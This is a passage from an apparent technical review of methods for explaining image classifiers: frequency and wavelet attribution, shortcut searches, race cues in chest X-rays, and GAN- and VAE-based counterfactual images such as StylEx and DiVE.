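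These results come from new networks, so they show only that each frequency band contains clues to race. When the team blurred only the test images, without retraining the network, the AUC fell sharply, to between 0.64 and 0.72 in the published article and between 0.59 and 0.64 in a table in the earlier version. A trained network may fail on blurred X-rays even though a new one could learn to predict race from them.

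### How the X-rays were taken

The filters showed that the clues survive almost any damage to the image, but not what the clues are. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the main explanation was hospitals X-raying patients of different races under different conditions. The networks worked on data from other hospitals and performed well even when the training pictures came from a single hospital or type of equipment. The team also noted that in two of the collections, all patients had been imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

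X-rays can differ even within one hospital. Patients who can stand usually have their chest X-rayed from back to front. For patients in bed, staff often bring a portable machine and take the picture from front to back, which changes the patient's posture and the exposure. If one racial group is more often X-rayed in bed, the view will help a model predict race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) for the finding that view position and similar settings contribute substantially to this recognition. They also report earlier work in which a model could identify race from only the number of pixels at each gray level. These counts keep differences in exposure and contrast but discard the arrangement of the anatomy.

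*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found a link between predicted race and how overexposed a chest X-ray looked. The study's expert panel suggested that portable X-ray machines might explain the link, since their exposure varies more. But higher collarbones, which are more common in portable X-rays, made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. This contradicts the panel's explanation, because if portable X-rays made that prediction more likely, higher collarbones should have done the same.

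*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well across institutions. The study attributes the race predictions to known confounders, which are patient characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups. This does not establish that the same is true for X-rays, where networks did generalize. Imaging conditions are probably part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

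### Being able to read race and using it

As with dataset signatures, a network that can recognize race does not necessarily use it for another task. Sutariya and Petersen studied networks trained only to detect disease, and trained a probe to predict race from each network's features. The probe's AUC was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert, which the networks had not seen in training. The team excluded side views but kept both standing and bedside frontal X-rays, so the difference between these two could still have helped the probe.

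They then tried to remove clues to race by altering the X-rays before training.

| Alteration | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Evening out local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

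Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it made race harder to predict on CheXpert and hardly affected diagnosis. But it didn't affect race prediction on MIMIC-CXR. The average gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups changed little on either dataset, from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert and from 0.033 to 0.035 on MIMIC-CXR.

Evidence on whether diagnostic networks use race is mixed. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Glocker and colleagues in which networks trained to detect disease encoded race about as much as a network trained only on ImageNet. If disease training adds no information about race, the network has probably learned this shortcut only slightly or not at all. But Trafton reports in the MIT news article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that networks able to predict race, gender and age seem to use those traits as shortcuts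 in diagnosis. A direct test would change only the clues to race and check whether the diagnosis changes, but no one has been able to isolate those clues.

### Unsuspected, unfamiliar and overlapping cues

The same problem limits every test in which a person chooses the alteration. A researcher who never thinks of JPEG compression will not vary it, so a network that depends on it may pass every test of color and texture. Software can do some of the guessing. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) used it to search for small sets of frequencies that are enough for networks trained on ImageNet to answer correctly.

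Altered pictures can also be unlike anything in the training data. When accuracy falls after patch shuffling, the network may have relied on shape, or the new edges between patches may have disrupted its predictions. Retraining on shuffled pictures removes the unfamiliarity, but then the test no longer measures the original network. Keeping the change within the range of ordinary photographs is safer, as with the slight color shifts that DeGrave and colleagues applied to skin images. Another check is to run the same altered pictures through a network known not to use the property. If its accuracy falls just as far, the drop probably comes from the alteration itself rather than from losing the property.

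Because cues overlap, a drop in accuracy can be attributed to the wrong one. Turning a photograph gray can hide a red berry on an equally bright green leaf, so a network that looks for round shapes may fail even though it never used color itself as a cue. A cue can also be missed when others carry the same information. Blacking out any one of nine cells in the chest X-rays barely affected race prediction, yet most of the cells contained strong clues to race. Suppressing two cues together can reveal some of this redundancy. When Burgert and colleagues did this on natural images, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only color.

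Accuracy can also hide effects. Suppose a pinker tint makes a skin classifier label ten more melanomas correctly and ten more harmless lesions incorrectly. Accuracy stays the same, although 20 answers have changed. Recording how much each picture's output changes, and in which direction, would reveal the dependence on tint.

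## Attribution by frequency and scale instead of pixel

Attribution by frequency or scale requires a less specific guess about what a network relies on than changing one property at a time, because it scores every frequency in the picture, or every size of detail at every place. The scores can show that a network relies on fine grain or overall brightness even if nobody suspected it.

This approach keeps the attribution method but changes the numbers that describe the image. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a set of frequencies, each extending over the whole image. A wavelet transform rewrites it as coefficients, each representing detail of one size at one place. Both transforms are reversible, so they lose no information, and an attribution method can score the new numbers just as it would score pixels.

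### From pixel scores to coefficient scores

Call the pixels $x$, the coefficients $z$ and the network's output $f$. The network accepts only pixels, so the effect of a coefficient on the output has to be traced through the pixels that it changes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_j}$$

The first factor is the ordinary pixel gradient. The second is how much pixel $i$ changes when coefficient $j$ grows slightly, which depends on the transform, not the network. Kasmi and colleagues use this rule in their Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM). Their software passes the coefficients through the inverse transform and then the network, and computes the gradient through both. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) similarly adapts a different attribution method by treating the inverse transform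 as an extra linear layer in front of the network.

In the four-pixel brightness model, the Haar transform (the simplest wavelet transform) describes the picture (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1) with four patterns.

| What the coefficient measures | Pattern | Value in the picture | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Left half against right half | (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5) | 0.6 | 0 |
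| First pixel against second | (0.71, -0.71, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Third pixel against fourth | (0, 0, 0.71, -0.71) | 0.28 | 0 |

Each coefficient is the sum of the picture's pixel values, each multiplied by the matching value in the pattern. Because the patterns are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others), the same calculation also converts the pixel gradient. That gradient is 0.25 everywhere, and it converts to a single nonzero entry, 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, for the first pattern, which represents overall brightness. The other three entries are 0 because the positive and negative parts cancel.

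Switching from pixels to frequency coefficients matters more for integrated gradients. With a black, mid-gray or white baseline, the first coefficient scores 0.6, 0.1 or -0.4, respectively, and the others score 0. The pixel version spread the same totals over a heatmap that looked like a copy of the picture.

Coefficient scores can also distinguish models that share a pixel heatmap. If we shorten the row of pixels in the earlier example to (0, 1, 1, 0), integrated gradients with a black baseline again gives the sharpness model and the center model the same pixel map, (0, 1, 1, 0). On the Haar coefficients, the sharpness model scores (0, 0, 1, 1), so all of its credit goes to fine detail. The center model scores (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), so half of its credit goes to overall brightness.

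Other pairs of models will still share a map. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to coefficients as well as pixels, so a high score for overall brightness doesn't establish whether brightening the picture would raise or lower the output. With photographs, software usually halves the resolution only a few times, which leaves a small blurred copy of the picture at the coarsest level instead of a single number. A network that used brightness would produce a roughly even map over that copy, and adding up the scores at each scale would be more informative than looking at the map.

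### What a high score at a fine scale can mean

A high score at the finest scale shows that differences between neighboring pixels matter. Fur, film grain, compression traces and the outline of an object all consist of such differences. Location helps somewhat in telling them apart, since scores along an outline suggest edges and scores spread evenly over a blank wall suggest grain. But a texture that fills the picture could produce much the same map as noise.

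The analyst's choice of wavelet also partly determines whether an interpretation refers to edges or texture. Kasmi and colleagues explain that the Haar wavelet describes a picture in terms of sudden transitions, while the smoother Daubechies wavelets bring out texture. Only the importance of a given scale at a given place doesn't depend on this choice.

Even an exact frequency can be hard to relate to something people recognize. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) removed one frequency at a time from small photographs and recorded the effect on the classifier. In its worked example, removing the highest-scoring frequencies made a barely visible difference.

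Kasmi and colleagues give an example where attribution by scale was useful. In aerial photographs with 20 centimeters to a pixel, a network found a solar panel in one photograph but missed it in a less noisy one from another source. Pixel attribution did little to explain why. The wavelet scores for the first photograph pointed to the finest scale, which covers details of 20 to 40 centimeters and contains most of the background noise. The team suggests that the network relied on that noise, which would be an image-wide shortcut of the kind that heatmaps miss. But the panel's own fine detail may also have differed between the photographs. A more direct test would be to add noise to the cleaner photograph and check whether the network then finds the panel.

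The coarsest coefficients reveal the pinkness model from earlier only if each color channel keeps its own signed score. One could also convert the channels reversibly to brightness, pinkness and the difference between green and blue. All the credit would then go to the image's overall pinkness, but someone would first have to choose pinkness as one of the three components.

### Hiding coefficients to see which ones matter

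Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, introduced an earlier method, the Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM), which needs no gradients. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the wavelet transform of the picture and lay a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the coefficients. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 64 coefficients.
2. Weaken the cells by different amounts, using masks from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which covers the possible combinations more evenly than random numbers do.
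3. Turn each masked transform back into a picture and run the network on it.
4. Give each cell its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output that involves this cell, alone or in combination with others.

With $K$ cells and $N$ samples, this takes $N(K+2)$ runs of the network. The team found that 8 samples were enough, or 6,288 runs per image. For a photograph of a fox, the method separated the fur in the ear (details of 1 to 2 pixels) from the ear's shape (2 to 4 pixels), while at the hind leg only the overall shape mattered.

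The main evaluation used μ-Fidelity, which resets random groups of features to a baseline and correlates the drop in the network's output with the scores of the features in the group. On 100 ImageNet pictures, WCAM scored between 0.11 and 0.20 on four networks, and integrated gradients scored between 0.11 and 0.14. When the team added up WCAM's scores across scales to get an ordinary heatmap, μ-Fidelity fell to between -0.04 and 0.02, so the good result came from the separation by scale. But coarse coefficients affect large areas, so removing them will probably change the output a lot. Ranking them highly therefore raises a method's score even if the ranking reveals little about the particular network.

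The team also tested whether the network relies on the same scales for pictures of the same class. They took 50 pictures from each of 20 ImageNet classes, added up each picture's scores at each scale, and compared the resulting profiles. The profiles of two pictures from the same class differed about as much as those of two pictures chosen at random. An auditor who sees that a network used fine detail in one picture of a fox therefore shouldn't assume that it does so for foxes in general.

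*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen et al., 2021) had already used masks on wavelet coefficients for a different purpose. Its method, CartoonX, looks for a small set of coefficients that is enough to preserve the network's output. It starts with all of them, replaces part of each with random noise, and adjusts the mask over 2,000 steps to retain as little as possible while keeping the output stable. The result is a simplified picture in which any remaining fine detail should matter to the network, because detail takes more coefficients to keep than smooth areas do. In one example, a network had labeled a photo of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the man seemed to be holding a baby.

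CartoonX displays its result in gray, which hides any tint, but its successor, ShearletX, keeps color. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) replaced wavelets with shearlets, elongated patterns at many angles that describe edges more compactly. They also penalized leftover brightness, which removes blurry areas that the network doesn't need. They report that ShearletX retains a color when it matters, such as the green of a frog, and may distort it otherwise. However, ShearletX, like CartoonX and WCAM, applies one mask to red, green and blue together, so a green patch could survive because the network needed its brightness.

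Masks can also create the evidence they are supposed to find. In one of the ShearletX team's examples, a pixel mask with no smoothness requirement drew the outline of a barn that wasn't in the photograph. The team proved that masking shearlet or wavelet coefficients can't create new edges in idealized continuous images, and they found very few new edges in 500 ImageNet pictures. This rules out one kind of false explanation but doesn't make the explanation unique, because a different set of coefficients might also be enough to preserve the model's answer.

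### WAM and its scores

WAM needs much less computation than WCAM because its basic version takes only one backward pass through the network. It also has a smoothed variant, which adapts SmoothGrad to wavelet coefficients, and an integrated variant, which adapts integrated gradients with all coefficients at zero as the baseline. Kasmi and colleagues recommend the smoothed variant for finding important details within a scale and the integrated variant for comparing scales.

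They evaluated both on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, mainly with two measures. Insertion starts from a blank input, adds the highest-scoring features first and measures how quickly the probability of the class rises. Deletion removes those features first and measures how quickly the probability falls. The table gives averages over the four networks.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μ-Fidelity (higher is better) |
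|---|---|---|---|
| WAM, smoothed | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| WAM, integrated | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.164 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.228 |
| SmoothGrad on pixels | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.222 |

WAM's advantage comes mostly from insertion; on μ-Fidelity, it was no better than the pixel methods. The insertion comparison may not be fair, because a few coarse coefficients already make a blurred but recognizable picture, whereas the same number of separate pixels makes specks on a black background. Kolek and colleagues tested part of this for CartoonX and found that adding wavelet coefficients in random order was no more efficient than adding pixels in random order. A stricter control would add the largest coefficients first, as image compression does, without using the network. If that did nearly as well as WAM, the high insertion scores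 would be weak evidence about the network. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) adds that better insertion scores do not guarantee better-localized explanations, and recommends a second, independent measure.

WAM also works on sound and three-dimensional scans. On 400 sound clips, its smoothed variant scored 0.449 on insertion, against 0.274 for Grad-CAM, but integrated gradients did far better on deletion, where lower is better (0.047 against 0.252). On adrenal gland scans, WAM had the best combined score with one type of network and did much worse than SmoothGrad with another.

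Some evidence doesn't depend on these measures. Earlier filtering experiments had found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples rely more on low frequencies than ordinary networks do, and both WCAM and WAM reproduced this pattern. WAM also depends on the network's weights, since its maps became less similar to the originals as the team randomized more layers of a trained network. The integrated variant changed less, which Kasmi and colleagues attribute to even random networks tending to favor coarse scales. Multiplying by the input could also explain it, since coarse coefficients are large in most photographs. Either way, a map dominated by coarse scales is weak evidence that a network has learned to use brightness.

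### Searching for frequencies that are enough on their own

WAM and WCAM explain one picture at a time. The search by Wang and colleagues looks for frequencies that a network relies on for a whole class. For ImageNet, it has six stages:

1. Divide the Fourier spectrum into large patches, 56 by 56 at first, and draw many random selections that each contain 60 percent of the patches.
2. Filter training pictures so that only the selected frequencies remain, run the network on them and record its error for each class.
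3. Keep the selections with the lowest error for each class.
4. Repeat the search inside one of these selections with smaller patches, down to 2 by 2 in the last stage.

Keeping 60 percent six times leaves about 5 percent of the spectrum. Because the selections are random, the search can find frequencies that are informative only in combination. The group's earlier method could miss these because it removed one frequency at a time. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, the new search found strong shortcuts for six classes and the old one for two. With only the frequencies the new search found for "airliner", the network recognized 88 percent of the pictures, compared with 8 percent with those the old search found. Searching all of ImageNet took about 220 hours, and the team estimates that the old method would take 8,500.

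The team then filtered the test pictures of each class and measured the share that the network still classified correctly. If the share exceeded a chosen threshold, they called the class subject to a shortcut. The most striking case was "window screen", where ResNet-18 recognized 66 percent of the full pictures and 94 percent of the filtered ones. This suggests that the removed frequencies only hindered recognition. But keeping only a few frequencies also creates stripes and grids, which could make many things look like a window screen. Running pictures of other classes through the same filter would show how often this happens.

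Networks generally did better on shortcut classes than on other classes when tested on ordinary pictures, pictures with added noise, blur or weather effects, and adversarial examples made with a standard method. They did worse on shortcut classes when tested on paintings, cartoons and toys, and about equally well on both groups when tested on sketches. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the shortcuts correspond to texture, which noise and small adversarial changes largely preserve but a painting replaces. A network can therefore pass several common robustness tests by using a shortcut that is still present in the test pictures.

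This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcuts, because the classes also differ in other ways. Those with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognize in photographs. Some of these sets of frequencies also may not be shortcuts in the usual sense. For example, "zebra" was one of the six classes with a strong shortcut, but stripes are a valid feature for identifying a zebra.

Low frequencies can be the problem in other kinds of pictures. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tissue samples, fabrics, types of ground and other subjects without a characteristic outline. They removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test pictures and attributed the loss of accuracy to that band. Most of the accuracy depended on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the team associates with shading and camera effects.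 When they trained new networks on pictures without these frequencies and removed them from the test pictures too, accuracy rose by up to 10 percent on ordinary test pictures and up to 40 percent on pictures with artificial fog.

The improvement is stronger evidence of a harmful shortcut than a high attribution score would be, because it shows that the networks could have learned something better. But it doesn't establish that shading was the harmful shortcut, because low frequencies account for most of the variation in a photograph, and removing them may also have made faint textures easier to learn.

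### Frequency signals with a known answer

The papers that introduced WCAM, WAM, CartoonX, ShearletX and the hierarchical search don't test these methods on a planted frequency shortcut. They rely on faithfulness scores, examples and agreement with earlier findings. *Beyond Spatial Explanations* (2024), which scores frequency bands in face recognition, also uses insertion and deletion curves. The closest WAM came to a test with a known answer was a recording of a crow with added noise. The noise didn't change the network's prediction, and the sound rebuilt from the highest-scoring coefficients contained the crow with most of the noise removed. This tests whether WAM leaves out something the network probably ignored, which is easier than finding a hidden signal it used.

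*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), the earlier study from Wang's group, planted frequency signals for another purpose, to study which frequencies networks learn. The team generated four sets of artificial images. One class contained patterns made of chosen frequencies, which the team removed from the other classes.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) planted a signal in the inputs of a trained network that identifies which of 25 image generators made a picture. The network's accuracy collapsed without high frequencies but survived the loss of low ones. To plant the signal, the researchers combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a known generator. The generator's signature had an effect even when the first picture was a real photograph or a plain gray field. It had a weaker effect when they scrambled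 the transplanted high-frequency detail, so most of the signal didn't depend on its arrangement across the picture. This is good evidence about what the network uses, but it came from altering the input, not from an attribution method.

Other methods from 2026 use frequency or wavelets to better map the image regions a network relies on. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds coarse structure before fine detail along the path from the baseline to the image, which makes the pixel map less noisy. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses wavelets to find small important regions in very large images, such as microscope slides. Neither method is designed to show which property of a region matters.

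A signal planted across the whole image should be easier to score in the wavelet description than on a pixel heatmap. For example, noise on every pixel is concentrated at the finest wavelet scales. Researchers could train one network that must use the noise and another that ignores it, then compare the share of the total score at those scales for each network.

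## Counterfactual images made with generative adversarial networks

A counterfactual image can show fine detail changing, while a high attribution score for that detail does not show what it is. Many methods for making counterfactual images use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other to produce realistic pictures.

### How a generative adversarial network works

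One of the two networks, the generator, turns a list of numbers into a picture. The other, the discriminator, receives either a real picture from the training collection or one from the generator, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator at telling the two apart and improving the generator at fooling it. If $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate for a picture $x$, and $G(z)$ is the picture the generator makes from the numbers $z$, the two networks push the same quantity in opposite directions:

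$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

If the discriminator gives real pictures 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the quantity is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about -0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can only guess and gives every picture 0.5, the quantity falls to about -1.39. In this basic design, the generator never receives a real picture. It learns from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the picture look more real.

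The possible lists of numbers make up the latent space. A small step in this space usually changes the picture slightly, and some steps change a single visible attribute. A toy generator with two latent numbers, $a$ and $b$, shows how such steps can help explain a classifier. It draws four gray pixels, $(a+b, a-b, a+b, a-b)$, so $a$ sets the brightness and $b$ the strength of a stripe. With $a$ = 0.6 and $b$ = 0.2, the picture is (0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4). The brightness model from earlier, which subtracts 0.5 from the mean, outputs 0.1 and classifies the picture as "bright". Changing $b$ doesn't affect the output. Lowering $a$ to 0.4 gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the classification becomes "dark". These two pictures differ only in brightness, so comparing them shows that the classifier uses brightness.

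Real generators have far more latent numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one means. To explain a classifier's answer for a particular photograph, a method also needs an encoder, which is a network that finds the latent numbers for that photograph. It then needs a way to find which changes to those numbers change the classifier's output.

### Progressive Exaggeration

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, built the classifier into the generator's training. Their generator receives the encoded photograph together with a desired classifier output, such as a 90 percent probability of "smiling". The team divided the range of possible outputs into equal bins, and each request names one bin. During training, the classifier stays fixed and the generator has to meet three demands:

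- The picture must look real to the discriminator.
- The classifier's output for the picture must be close to the requested one.
- If the request equals the classifier's current output, the generator must return the original photograph. If it has already altered the photograph, asking for the original output must undo the alteration.

The third requirement discourages needless changes, since the generator must be able to reverse any change it makes. The method needs the classifier's output and gradient but no access to its inner layers. After training, a user can request a series of classifier outputs from 0 to 1 and see the property grow stronger from picture to picture, which is the exaggeration in the method's name.

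The team tested the method on celebrity faces and chest X-rays, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. For a classifier that detects an enlarged heart, the heart in the generated X-rays grew as the requested output rose, as it should if the classifier uses heart size. A face-recognition network matched the counterfactual to the original person in 85 percent of cases for "smiling" and 72 percent for "young". Identity is harder to preserve when changing age because age affects the whole face.

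The team also planted a shortcut by training a smile classifier on pictures in which everyone who smiled was a man. When set to add a smile, the generator also changed the person's apparent gender in 12 percent of pictures, compared with 7 percent for a classifier trained on balanced data. When set to remove a smile, it changed apparent gender in 35 percent, compared with 8 percent. Online workers then viewed counterfactuals for the biased classifier and chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" described the change. A majority chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5 percent of the pictures. The bias was easier to see next to counterfactuals for the unbiased classifier, but the team points out that an auditor would not normally have an unbiased classifier for comparison.

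*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) compared an extended version of the method, which ties the generator to the classifier, with CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one group to another without using the classifier. A counterfactual counted as successful if it changed the classifier's output by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. For three chest conditions, the extended method succeeded 91 to 98 percent of the time and CycleGAN 43 to 57 percent. CycleGAN's pictures were more realistic, however, so a realistic picture does not necessarily explain the classifier well.

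### StylEx and the search for separate attributes

Progressive Exaggeration makes all its changes at once, so if a face becomes paler, more wrinkled and grayer-haired, the viewer can't tell how much each change contributed to the classifier's output. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which looks for attributes that can change one at a time.

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts its latent numbers into "style" numbers, which control the layers of the generator. Earlier work had found that a single style number, or coordinate, often controls one recognizable attribute. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 learns without the classifier, so its coordinates may not include the attributes that the classifier uses. The StylEx team therefore trained the encoder, generator and discriminator together and involved the classifier in two ways. They gave the generator the classifier's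 output for the original photograph, and they added a classifier loss, a penalty that grows when the classifier responds differently to the reconstruction than to the original. Other penalties make the reconstruction resemble the original. Unlike Progressive Exaggeration, this training doesn't ask for a changed answer. StylEx looks for changes afterward, with a search called AttFind:

1. Take pictures that the classifier does not assign to the target class, such as "dog".
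2. For every picture, move each style coordinate up and then down, and record how much the classifier's score for "dog" changes.
3. Average the changes over the pictures and select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. Skip coordinates that raise the score in both directions, because their effect is inconsistent.
4. Set aside the pictures in which the selected change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

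Setting pictures aside helps the search find attributes that matter for only a few pictures. Suppose coordinate A raises the scores of four cat pictures by 3, 3, 3 and 0, coordinate B by 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, and coordinate C by 0, 0, 0 and 4. The search selects A first and sets aside the first three pictures. It then selects C, although B has a higher average than C over all four. The search might find a shortcut present in only a minority of pictures in the same way.

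For the cat and dog classifier, the top attributes included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. For classifiers of diseased leaves and a retinal disease, the attributes matched known signs. The team stresses that these attributes describe the classifier and may reflect its biases.

Two user studies tested whether people could recognize the StylEx attributes. In one, participants saw two animations of one attribute changing and had to pick which of two further animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92 to 98 percent of the time across four classifiers, compared with 65 to 91 percent for coordinates that an earlier method had selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2. In the other, participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of a classifier that judges age, and the descriptions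 had a word in common for all but one of the StylEx attributes. These tests show that the attributes are distinct and easy to name, but not that people can use them to discover a fault.

The team also tested 1,000 pictures to see how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's answer, using generators trained with and without the classifier.

| Classifier | Flip rate without classifier in training (%) | Flip rate with it (%) |
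|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Perceived age | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Wild cat species | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Retinal disease | 0.0 | 100 |

Including the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinal images, where the disease appears in small details. Cats and dogs look so different that the search needed 40 attributes to flip 94 percent of the pictures. A high flip rate partly results from the method, because AttFind selects coordinates for their effect on the output. The flip rate shows that the selected changes are enough to flip the classification, but not that the part a viewer notices causes the flip.

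Researchers have also used StylEx on other kinds of images. For example, *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) applied it to chest X-rays and added a faster way to find the attributes.

### What two pictures show that a heatmap cannot

*Explaining in Style* and *GANterfactual* both give the limits of heatmaps as one reason to use GAN-based methods. The first mentions size and color, and the second mentions texture. A counterfactual image avoids these limits because it has a full set of color values at each location, where a heatmap has only a single score.

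This advantage disappears if software reduces the pair to a difference map. Suppose a skin pixel changes from (0.80, 0.60, 0.50) in red, green and blue to (0.85, 0.58, 0.48). The viewer sees a slightly pinker patch. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, which add up to 0.09. The sum would be the same if red had fallen and the other two had risen. If every pixel changes this way, the map is uniform. Both studies by Singla and colleagues made such maps to compare their method with heatmaps, which is a reasonable use, but someone looking for a tint or a texture should compare the pictures themselves.

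### DiVE and the problem of obvious explanations

A counterfactual for a smile classifier will usually add or remove a smile. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues call such explanations trivial because they reveal nothing about the classifier's faults (*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, 2021). Their method, DiVE, is meant to find other attributes that change the classifier's answer, such as hair color.

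Instead of a GAN, DiVE uses a variational autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder trained together to compress pictures into a few latent numbers and rebuild them. Its training encourages each latent number to control a separate attribute. For each photograph, DiVE searches for several changes to the latent numbers at once. Each change should flip the classifier's answer, alter the picture as little as possible and differ from the other changes.

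To find attributes other than the obvious one, DiVE measures how strongly each latent number affects the classifier's output and sorts the numbers into groups that act together. Each counterfactual may change only one group, so most of them cannot change the strongest attribute. A counterfactual counted as non-trivial if it fooled the classifier but not a second network trained on other face pictures. For an age classifier, 51 percent of DiVE's counterfactuals were non-trivial, compared with 5 percent for Progressive Exaggeration. Without the grouping, DiVE still reached 44 percent, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the method.

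The strongest attribute is not always trivial. If a melanoma classifier relies mainly on a pink tint, tint will be in the most influential group of attributes, and an auditor who skips that group's counterfactual would miss the shortcut.

Rodríguez and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the biased smile classifier. They measured how often each method changed gender and compared that rate with their estimate of the classifier's actual bias.

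| Classifier and requested change | Progressive Exaggeration (%) | DiVE (%) | Reference value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, add smile | 12 | 22 | 75 |
| Biased, remove smile | 35 | 36 | 67 |
| Unbiased, add smile | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| Unbiased, remove smile | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Both methods changed gender more often for the biased classifier, but far less often than the reference values suggest they should have. A set of counterfactuals can therefore greatly understate how much a classifier relies on a shortcut.

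### What the generator leaves out

A generator can't draw features it hasn't learned. If the toy generator had learned only brightness and always set $b$ to zero, it would redraw the striped picture as four equal grays, and no step in its latent space could show that a classifier uses stripes. The StylEx generator had this problem with the retinal pictures when it was trained without the classifier. It produced only healthy eyes, so its flip rate was zero. Adding the classifier loss fixed this by penalizing the generator for leaving out details that affect the classifier's answer.

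Fine detail is especially likely to be lost. Singla and colleagues reported in 2019 that their generator preserved the shape and size of the lungs but had trouble with the breasts and collarbones. In 2021, they noted that a GAN with an encoder may ignore small or uncommon details. They added a loss that compares the original with its reconstruction in each part of the anatomy and checks whether a detector still finds objects such as pacemakers. This raised the share of images that kept a pacemaker from 40 to 52 percent, and the share that kept other hardware from 32 to 63 percent. Many objects still disappeared, though the detector was only 80 percent accurate.

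DeGrave and colleagues switched to a different generator design, which reproduced the hairs in skin photographs that the original design had lost. Researchers still build on StyleGAN2 and have to work around its loss of detail. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) edit a different set of StyleGAN2's internal numbers to preserve more detail. However, their method compares two collections of images, such as those of healthy people and patients, without using a classifier, so it can show how the collections differ but not which difference a particular classifier relies on.

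Film grain and compression traces vary from one pixel to the next, so they are much finer than hairs or pacemakers. None of these remedies directly tests whether the generator preserves such traces. If a classifier relies on grain and the generator smooths it away, the counterfactual may show some other attribute that also changes the output, and the auditor will not see the grain. A simple check is to reconstruct the photographs without requesting any change and run the classifier on the reconstructions. If many predictions change, the generator has lost something the classifier uses. Invertible networks avoid this loss because they can rebuild every picture exactly.

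### Attributes that move together

Generators also learn which attributes occur together. Suppose the brighter pictures in the toy generator's training set always had stronger stripes. The generator might then learn a single latent number $t$, with $a = t$ and $b = t/3$. Lowering $t$ from 0.6 to 0.4 changes (0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4) to about (0.53, 0.27, 0.53, 0.27). The classifier's answer still changes to "dark", but the stripes also become fainter, so a viewer could conclude that the classifier uses contrast.

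*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that ACE, a method that does not use a GAN, sometimes added dark patches to women's chins when it made them look older, apparently because beards and age are correlated in pictures of men. In the skin-lesion audit, DeGrave and colleagues saw darker background skin in many "malignant" counterfactuals but could not tell whether it represented skin tone or lighting, because the generator may mix the two.

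StylEx and DiVE reduce this problem by searching for attributes that can be adjusted separately, but they can find only those that the generator already represents separately. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that DiVE would fail if its latent numbers were heavily entangled. Changing the suspected property directly, as with the color shifts on skin photographs, is more reliable, but there is no comparably simple way to change only a lesion's pigment pattern.

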